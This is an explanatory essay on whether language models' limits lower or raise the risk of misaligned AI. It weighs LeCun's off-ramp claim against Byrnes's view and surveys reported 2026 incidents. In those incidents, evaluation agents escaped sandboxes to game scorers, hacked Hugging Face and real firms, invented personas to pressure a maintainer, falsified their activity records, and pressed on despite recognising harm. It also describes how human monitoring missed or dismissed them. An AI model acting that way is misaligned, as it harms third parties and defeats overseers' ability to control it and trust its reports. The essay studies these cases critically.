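# Whether the limits of language models lower or raise the risk of misaligned AI

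## What the off-ramp claim says and what has to be decided

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to make them useful. Much of the AI industry has bet that better LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some researchers instead hold the off-ramp claim, which is that LLMs will not lead to AGI however much they improve, and that reaching it will require a different kind of AI, a successor system.

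People who accept the claim draw opposite conclusions about safety. Some infer that dangerous AI is far away, while others worry more because they expect whatever replaces language models to be harder to control than a chatbot. The differences between language models and the systems that might replace them help explain this disagreement.

### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained how it works in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Developers take a passage, hide the next word, and train the network to predict it from the words before. The next word can't be predicted with certainty, so the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token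 is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

Pretraining adjusts the network to make the tokens that people wrote more probable. It increases the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) over the whole training text, which LeCun put at around 10^13 tokens. This sum measures only how well the network predicts what a person wrote next, and includes no term for outcomes in the world. Pretraining is therefore a case of imitative learning, in which observed human behaviour directly becomes the system's own behaviour.

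A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it partly with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions that earn a numerical reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate several answers to a question, and developers train a second network, the "reward model", to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check, such as running unit tests on a program or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer.

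RLVR suits subjects where answers are easy to check. LeCun made a related point in a keynote at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He acknowledged that language models are smart in coding and mathematics, where they can "invent new things a little bit", and said one reason is that a computer can verify a program or a theorem automatically.

Current language models are already a mixture, trained first by imitation and then by reward. Anyone who draws a sharp line between imitative LLMs and reward-driven successors has to account for this.

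### Reward, planning and misalignment

A reward function is the rule, usually code, that determines a system's reward. (A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) RL differs from predicting text mainly in that it maximises the expected reward of the system's own actions, so any behaviour that raises that reward counts as an improvement, even if no human has ever behaved that way.

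Planning uses the same sort of number, but at the point when the system is choosing what to do. A planner needs a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an action. It runs possible sequences of actions through the model and carries out the one with the best predicted score. LeCun's usual example, included in the excerpts in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The score is his distance from Paris, which the planner tries to minimize. He splits the trip into reaching the airport and catching a plane, then splits the first part into finding a taxi, getting down to the street and standing up from his chair. He told Fridman that nobody yet knows how to train a system to find such levels of planning for itself.

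Misalignment means an AI pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. It can come about in more than one way:

- **Specification gaming** is earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. A coding system that earns reward for passing tests might delete the tests that fail.
- **Goal misgeneralization** is learning an aim that matched the reward in training and departs from it in new situations. A cleaning robot that trained in rooms where everything on the floor was rubbish might learn to clear floors, and then throw away a child's toys.

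Neither example sounds like a catastrophe. The larger worry depends on instrumental convergence, which means that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, tend to be useful for very different aims. A capable system with a harmless-sounding but unintended aim could therefore still have a reason to resist correction. It could also have a reason to scheme, which means behaving well so that it can pursue hidden aims later. Scheming is a particular problem for testers because a scheming system would behave well in tests.

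### Where the claim comes from

The phrase dates from 4 February 2023, when LeCun posted on Twitter: *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. The idea goes back to at least 2012, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote of deep learning in *The New Yorker* that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

By September 2023, the wording of LeCun's sentence had changed to "On the road to AGI" in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a paper on what language models can and cannot do. LeCun himself prefers to speak of human-level AI. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) quotes him as arguing that "there is no such thing as AGI", since human intelligence is itself nowhere near general. For questions of risk, the two terms mean nearly the same thing, but definitions vary in how much a system must be able to do. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI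 luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires *all* human cognitive capabilities, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system could do most office work and still not qualify.

LeCun explained his reasons in the Fridman interview. He said that intelligent behaviour needs four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Language models, he said, either lack these abilities or have them only in "a very primitive way". He still said that a whole ecosystem of applications could grow around the models.

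LeCun also compared the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a child takes in through sight. At two bytes a token, 10^13 tokens come to 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex, roughly fifty times as much as the text. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that text contains too little information to replace that experience.

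The figures are less certain than they look. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for the optic nerve, a tenth of LeCun's number, which would cut the child's lead to about fivefold. It adds that the real information content of the visual stream is probably lower by orders of magnitude. Fridman had raised a similar objection, that language is already highly compressed. A count of raw bytes can at most make the argument plausible, because it doesn't measure how much a learner could get out of either source.

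LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the claim. He has not softened it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in a lecture on 1 April 2026 he said of the hundreds of billions of dollars staked on language models reaching human-level intelligence, "It's complete BS." He said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path.

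Others hold weaker versions of the claim. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI but that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. He listed continual learning among the gaps, meaning lasting change to what a system knows and can do while it is in use. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejects the claim. Kahn reports that Amodei expected AI models to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

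### Two inferences from one premise

The reassuring inference runs as follows.

1. Language models cannot reach AGI.
2. AI has to reach AGI before it is dangerous.
3. Therefore dangerous AI is distant.

LeCun made a similar argument in February 2024, saying that fear of powerful models was largely imaginary because the technology had not even reached the level of a cat (*Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024).

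The argument is not valid as it stands. Premises 1 and 2 show only that the danger will not come from a language model. To conclude that the danger is distant, one must also assume that the successor to language models is distant, and the limits of LLMs don't establish that. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the timing depends on how large a change is needed and how soon somebody makes it.

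Premise 2 is also open to doubt, partly on LeCun's own evidence. Speaking at Brown about the LLM agents that companies now sell, he said that building systems which act without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He may be right about the cause, but systems he places well short of human-level intelligence still did real damage, so premise 2 holds only if "dangerous" means something much worse.

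The alarming inference starts from the same place.

1. Language models cannot reach AGI.
2. The successor that does reach it will run on reward and planning.
3. Such systems are harder to align than language models.
4. Therefore the eventual risk is greater than it would be if language models had reached AGI.

Its best-known defender is the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects "brain-like AGI", his term for a future system that uses the learning methods of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a June 2025 post, he predicts that such AI will be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first. He knows he is in a minority, and guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

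This argument also has a gap. A successor that is harder to align is riskier only if researchers fail to overcome the added difficulty before it arrives, and they would have more time to do so if it arrived late.

LeCun agrees with more of the alarming inference than his reputation suggests. He too expects successors that plan towards an objective, although he would keep the use of RL to a minimum. But he rejects premise 3 and argues the reverse. He told Fridman that language models are "not controllable", whereas a system that optimises an objective can have guardrails written into that objective. He thinks human-level AI will come, and he is calm about it partly because he thinks it is distant and partly because he expects engineers to make it safe by gradual correction, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes expects the same broad class of machine to act against its makers. They would still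 disagree about this even if everyone agreed about what LLMs can't do.

The reassuring inference is about when AGI arrives, and the alarming one is about how badly things are likely to go once it has. Both conclusions can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models would have produced AGI in 2030 with a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and that their successor will produce it in 2050 with a one in three chance. The danger then comes later and is also greater. If premise 1 is false and language models can reach AGI, both arguments fail, but it is still an open question whether an AGI built from a language model would be aligned.

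### What a reader has to judge

Reaching a view about risk from the off-ramp claim requires several judgements, each of which depends partly on the ones before it.

1. Which limit of language models is at issue. "Text alone is not enough" is a much weaker claim than "nothing with a language model inside it will do".
2. Whether AI must be generally intelligent to be dangerous. If not, the reassuring inference fails even when its first premise is true.
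3. What range of dates the claim supports, given that "not by this route" is not a date.
4. How much warning a new kind of AI would give. This turns on takeoff, the passage from AI of modest ability to AI far beyond human ability, which could be fast or slow.
5. Which of the safety properties of present models come from imitating human text, and might vanish if developers stop relying on imitation.
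6. How a brain-like reinforcement learner could become misaligned, and how well the evidence supports each step of that story.
7. Whether the safety plans on offer for successor systems, LeCun's among them, would work.
8. How much of today's alignment research would still apply to a system of another kind.
9. How the dates and the difficulty combine into one estimate of risk, since extra time and extra difficulty pull in opposite directions.
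10. Which research deserves priority while nobody knows what the successor will look like.
11. Whether the claim, if true, is a good reason not to regulate AI now.

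## Establish which limit of language models is being claimed

"Language models will not lead to AGI" can mean at least four things:

- The *scaling claim*: more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network) will not produce AGI.
- The *recipe claim*: the whole current recipe will fail too, meaning pretraining plus RL, tools and long written reasoning.
- The *architecture claim*: AGI needs a different network design or learning method, though still within deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.
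- The *hybrid claim*: deep learning must be combined with something else, usually symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and concepts.

These claims differ in how much has to change. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats AI methods as a family tree and considers how recent a common ancestor AGI and language models will share. The tree starts with neural networks in the 1950s, followed by modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, and long reasoning in 2024. If only the scaling claim is true, the missing piece may already be in use, since developers added RL and long reasoning years ago. If the recipe claim is true, something is still missing, but we don't know how big it is. Under the architecture claim, AGI branches off somewhere around the transformer, so its builders could keep much of today's hardware and know-how. The hybrid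 claim puts the branch further back, but that doesn't make AGI more distant, because symbolic software already exists and the remaining work may be joining it to a network.

### Who holds which claim

LeCun claims that the limit lies in the architecture. In *World Models*, the slides for his April lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but asks why it still can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) reports that on another slide he told anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs.

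His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is still deep learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that a generative model predicts the next word or pixel itself, while JEPA compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts within that summary, which lets it discard unimportant detail. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

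Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also holds the architecture claim, but he objects to how language models learn. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he complains that their weights never change after release. He calls language models a scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and he estimates that language use is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

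The obvious fix is to keep training the model while people use it, but this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which an update on one new example changes weights all over the network and damages what it already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network started with. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his larger design, a model-based reinforcement learner in which every component learns continually.

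Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that developers couldn't simply apply these algorithms to an existing model, but could use them to train a new foundation model from scratch. So a system that closely resembles a language model could still have what Sutton says language models lack.

Byrnes belongs in the same group. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, the podcast host Liron pressed him on how far LLMs had come. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but granted that if he had been forced to guess, he would have been surprised by how powerful they are. He has also withdrawn his old prediction that they would "plateau", though his wording has changed more than his position. He said LLMs may keep improving, as chess engines keep getting better at chess, while some of their shortcomings never go away.

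François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests discussed below, is harder to place. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", which is the scaling claim. But his company Ndea is building a hybrid of deep learning and program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that solves the problem. According to Summify's automated summary of a later talk, he called the focus on scaling LLMs possibly suboptimal and program synthesis more efficient. If the summary is accurate, he has softened a good deal, because an inefficient approach could still lead to AGI.

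Marcus holds the hybrid claim, arguing in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that pure LLMs will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques. On 9 May 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote on X that his much-mocked 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was about pure scaling, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved him right. Claude Code combines a language model with a code interpreter and a harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions. Later that month Marcus (2026) called the spread of such tools "absolute vindication".

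Marcus has a point about the 2022 argument. But if harnesses and interpreters count as the symbolic half of a hybrid system, then his hybrid claim is compatible with today's methods reaching AGI. Marcus has also told Communications of the ACM that combining LLM-like and classical reasoning would not be enough for a system that can observe something and build a structured representation of how it works. That further requirement would put AGI out of reach of current products, but Claude Code doesn't show that it is necessary.

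### What the tests have shown

Nobody has fully tested the scaling claim, because companies changed how they trained models first. The evidence modestly supports it. The Decoder reports that Chollet points to GPT-4.5, a very large model that lagged far behind humans on his puzzles. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but the same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working.

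ARC-AGI tests the recipe claim more directly. Chollet designed the series to measure whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In a January 2025 passage on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" beyond memorised skill, but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. According to Summify, agents saturated the harder ARC-AGI-2 through loops of RL after pretraining, so their success depended on the recipe and not on scale alone.

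ARC-AGI-3 drops the system into an interactive environment and measures how efficiently it explores. Humans can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published these results in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026):

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
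| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Even the lower figure is far higher than the one from six months earlier, though ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

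METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so that result does not establish a precise horizon or a continuing trend. A 16-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can work dependably for 16 hours, since it fails half the tasks of that length.

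These results greatly weaken the claim that the current recipe can't cope with unfamiliar problems. In one of his April slides, LeCun asks why AI can't solve a new problem on first sight by searching for a solution. That was a fair question when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was half a percent, but it is much less fair now, at least for problems on a screen. Defenders of the recipe claim have lost two of their best pieces of evidence, but the claim could still be true, because a system can pass every one of these tests and still fall short of the full range of intellectual work.

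Neither test involves a physical body, so neither addresses LeCun's dinner table example. The evidence is mixed on his deeper complaint, that LLMs have no proper model of the world. Learning to predict can produce a world model, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model is sound. In one experiment, a small GPT trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In another, transformers trained on driving directions in New York predicted turns almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

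The hybrid claim has been tested less. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic methods, says its system designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet based on a butterfly's wing. The Transformer journalist and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got similar designs, which looked passable to them, though they say they are untrained. Scientists had also been publishing on such structures for decades. If an ordinary language model can roughly match the system's design, the design is not much evidence that language models need a symbolic partner.

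### The claim about continual learning

The claim about continual learning has held up best. Byrnes makes the most careful case for it in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He defines "real" continual learning as building new ways of understanding, each on top of the last, rather than just keeping track of more information.

Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches a game-playing RL agent improve from random play over a million steps, and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to continue as the agent would. The agent improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, but the frozen transformer has to reproduce that learning using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn is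 to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer imitating.

Byrnes also proposes a test in which an LLM is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, given linear algebra textbooks in its context window (the text it can read at once), and asked to take the subject further. He predicts that it would fail because the concepts depend on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication. The model would have to work out all the concepts again for every token it writes, in a limited number of layers. He thinks its own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to make sense of them in the same way as the textbooks.

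A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers and that RL could train it to do this well. The commenter added that automating AI research might not require learning as much as a whole new field. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment yet, so both arguments are plausible but untested.

METR's results don't settle the question either. Byrnes replied to another reader that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. That may be right, but a sceptic can always decide afterwards that a task needed no real learning. The linear algebra test is valuable because Byrnes committed himself in advance. ARC-AGI-3 does show that a model can learn the rules of a small world as it goes, presumably with its weights fixed, but that is much less than inventing a field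 of mathematics.

Byrnes says that his post does not rule out LLMs scaling to superintelligence, and that a program that kept retraining an LLM might or might not work. A similar kind of retraining already happens on a small scale. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the company Cursor updates the weights of its code-completion model using batches of data from many users. He counts this as continual learning, though a user can't teach their own copy anything specific that way.

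Others expect the gap to close soon. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and memory will make a modest form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Memory that lets an assistant recall last week's work could meet Douglas's standard but not Byrnes's. The claim that language models don't learn on the job is correct for most current products, but it is unproven that no language model ever could. The current limit matters for alignment because safety testers now examine a model that stays fixed.

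### Evidence for one claim, conclusions about another

Sceptics often give evidence for the scaling claim and then conclude that AGI needs a new architecture, or something beyond deep learning. For example, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on a survey of 475 AI experts. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The post presents this as majority support for Chollet's view of LLMs. But someone could give that answer and still expect language models to reach AGI with a new kind of RL training or better memory. The survey report also made a similar jump, from doubts about scaling to doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient.

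Transformer quotes a remark LeCun made before he left Meta that could lead to the same mistake: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Many people who work on LLMs could agree, because the word "just" limits the claim to scaling alone. His advice not to work on LLMs at all needs a separate argument.

Some of the evidence doesn't support the scaling claim. In Fortune (2025), Marcus listed among the "cracks" in scaling the payments company Klarna's retreat from its all-in stance on AI and Humane's cancellation of its AI Pin, a wearable gadget. Companies can misjudge their customers or build bad gadgets regardless of the limits of neural networks.

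A few questions usually bring out which claim a speaker holds:

- Would you say the same of a model with heavy RL training, tools and a good memory? Someone who says no holds only the scaling claim.
- If a model were built like today's but its weights kept changing in use, would you still call it a language model? Two people can agree on what is missing and disagree only about this.
- Could a neural network trained by gradient descent supply the missing piece? Yes points to the architecture claim, and no to the hybrid claim.
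- Do a code interpreter and a harness count as the symbolic part? If they do, Claude Code is already a hybrid and the claim sets no limit on its successors.
- Do you think language models can't reach AGI, or that they are a wasteful way to get there?
- What task will the current recipe still fail at in two years, and what result would change your mind?

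## Check whether a system must be generally intelligent to be dangerous

The reassuring inference assumes that AI has to reach AGI before it is dangerous. This sounds plausible while "dangerous" stays vague, but AI can do harm in several ways, and they call for different abilities:

- *Misuse*: a person uses the system to do harm on purpose. The system only has to be good at the one thing that person needs.
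- *Accidents from unreliability*: the system does its job badly. This takes very little ability.
- *Harm from unintended aims*: the system is misaligned, and able enough to get past whatever stands in its way.

None of these requires the full range of human intellectual ability. Developers and governments already treat misuse as a danger of current models. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on two later Anthropic models. These were precautions, so they are evidence of what officials feared but don't show that anyone had misused the models.

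Quite weak models can cause accidents. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model came across a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The tip went to spam, so the police spent no time on it. The model carried out a vague instruction without regard for what a police form is for, and nothing suggests it had a hidden aim.

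Unintended aims matter most here, and 2026 produced several well-documented cases.

### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. It had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in its products, and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

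OpenAI let in two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over a channel OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an exercise that was impossible by mistake, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and the investigators think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.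 Their account of motives is therefore less certain than their account of the basic sequence of events.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic went through 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret they had to find.

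In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran during the roughly one hour it was online. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

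The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one run.

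In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters to test the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

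### Misalignment or a badly set task?

The set-up was faulty in each of these cases, which could seem to explain everything that happened. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

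But a badly set task doesn't rule out misalignment. A student given an unanswerable exam question can say so. If the student breaks into the examiner's office instead, the faulty question explains why they were stuck but not why they broke in. OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could solve the exercises, but the agents pursued a passing score, which is specification gaming. The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

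To separate the two explanations, Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, with the evidence edited, to see whether their behaviour changed. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when added clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. Its behaviour therefore looks largely like the result of a badly set task, though it was still reckless not to check. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it carried on in most of the replays.

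Mythos 5 had the worst results. In the malicious package case, stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and withdrew its July interpretation. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

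On 23 October Anthropic and AISI both published follow-up studies of the case with the invented people. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, against 0 to 13% for three other models. All four models faced much the same flawed situation, so the task alone can't account for the difference. (The transcript was Mythos 5's own, which may have made it easier for Mythos 5 to carry on where it left off.)

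According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic's researchers also used the replays to test whether a warning helps. When they added a note before the attack began, telling the model that its actions could hurt real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps, the model's own progress notes had led it to treat the plan as sound. This is worrying for anyone who plans to correct an agent halfway through a long job.

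AISI (2026) likewise treats failures of alignment as one cause of the incident. Newer models seem to do better, though still not well. In a simulated copy of such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of the tests. The latter two misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to the real world.

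The agents in these cases were misaligned in a limited way. They were trying to finish an exercise or pass its scorer, and no investigation has reported that they had long-term goals of their own. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, a term that fits if the genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Some agents were deceptive, though. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. The agent in AISI's worst case edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it.

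### The sceptics' reading

In his Brown University lecture, LeCun complained that agents act without foreseeing the results. This suggests a different diagnosis, that the incidents are accidents caused by unreliability. On that view, the remedy is to build agents that can foresee consequences, and to run current agents in a better sandbox until then.

This explains some of what happened. The unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real, and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. A system with a more accurate picture of the world would not have believed that. But early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", and then reasoned that none of this was real. In AISI's tests, it often acknowledged when asked that going on would cause harm, but continued anyway. Better foresight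 doesn't help much if the system already foresees the harm and proceeds. A sceptic could reply that writing about harm is different from using a prediction to choose an action. That may be right, but then the system lacks the link between prediction and choice, which is very close to what other people call the alignment problem.

Sceptics can also point out that all this happened in tests, with safeguards off, and that people stopped it. The first part is important. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The record on stopping things is much less comforting:

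- OpenAI staff had seen agents using an improvised message board in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it need not be stopped.
- OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that it learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.
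- The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself missed the January incident until August.
- AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

In September Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its October disclosures weaken that judgement a little. Engadget reports that Mythos 5, asked only to identify the location in a photo, went directly to the server behind a government property map to get the map's data. In a statistics task, it took data from a state agency's website without paying the fee. Both cases were mild and came from tests, but neither task involved hacking.

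### From serious damage to catastrophe

Models that are not AGI, according to the off-ramp claim, broke into several companies and tried to deceive a stranger, so a system can cause harm without being AGI. This leaves only the narrower premise that a system must be AGI to cause a catastrophe, such as killing a large part of humanity or taking lasting control.

In the LessWrong essay *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, yrimon writes that a system short of superintelligence would need three things to be that dangerous: a goal that holds across copies and over time, the ability to get away with forbidden acts, and the ability to build an improved version of itself that keeps the same goal.

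Hundreds of separate copies of the Hugging Face agents worked on common projects. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest, and together they did things that none could have done alone. A test of one copy can therefore understate what a thousand copies will do, which is another reason not to tie danger to how intelligent a single system is. But the common goal came from the exercises OpenAI had set, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the runs had ended.

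The agents did a good deal without being stopped for a few days, mostly because nobody was watching closely, and they left an enormous amount of evidence of their actions. As for the last requirement, none of these investigations describes an agent building a better version of itself. Anthropic says that in its first three incidents Claude never copied itself out of the test environment.

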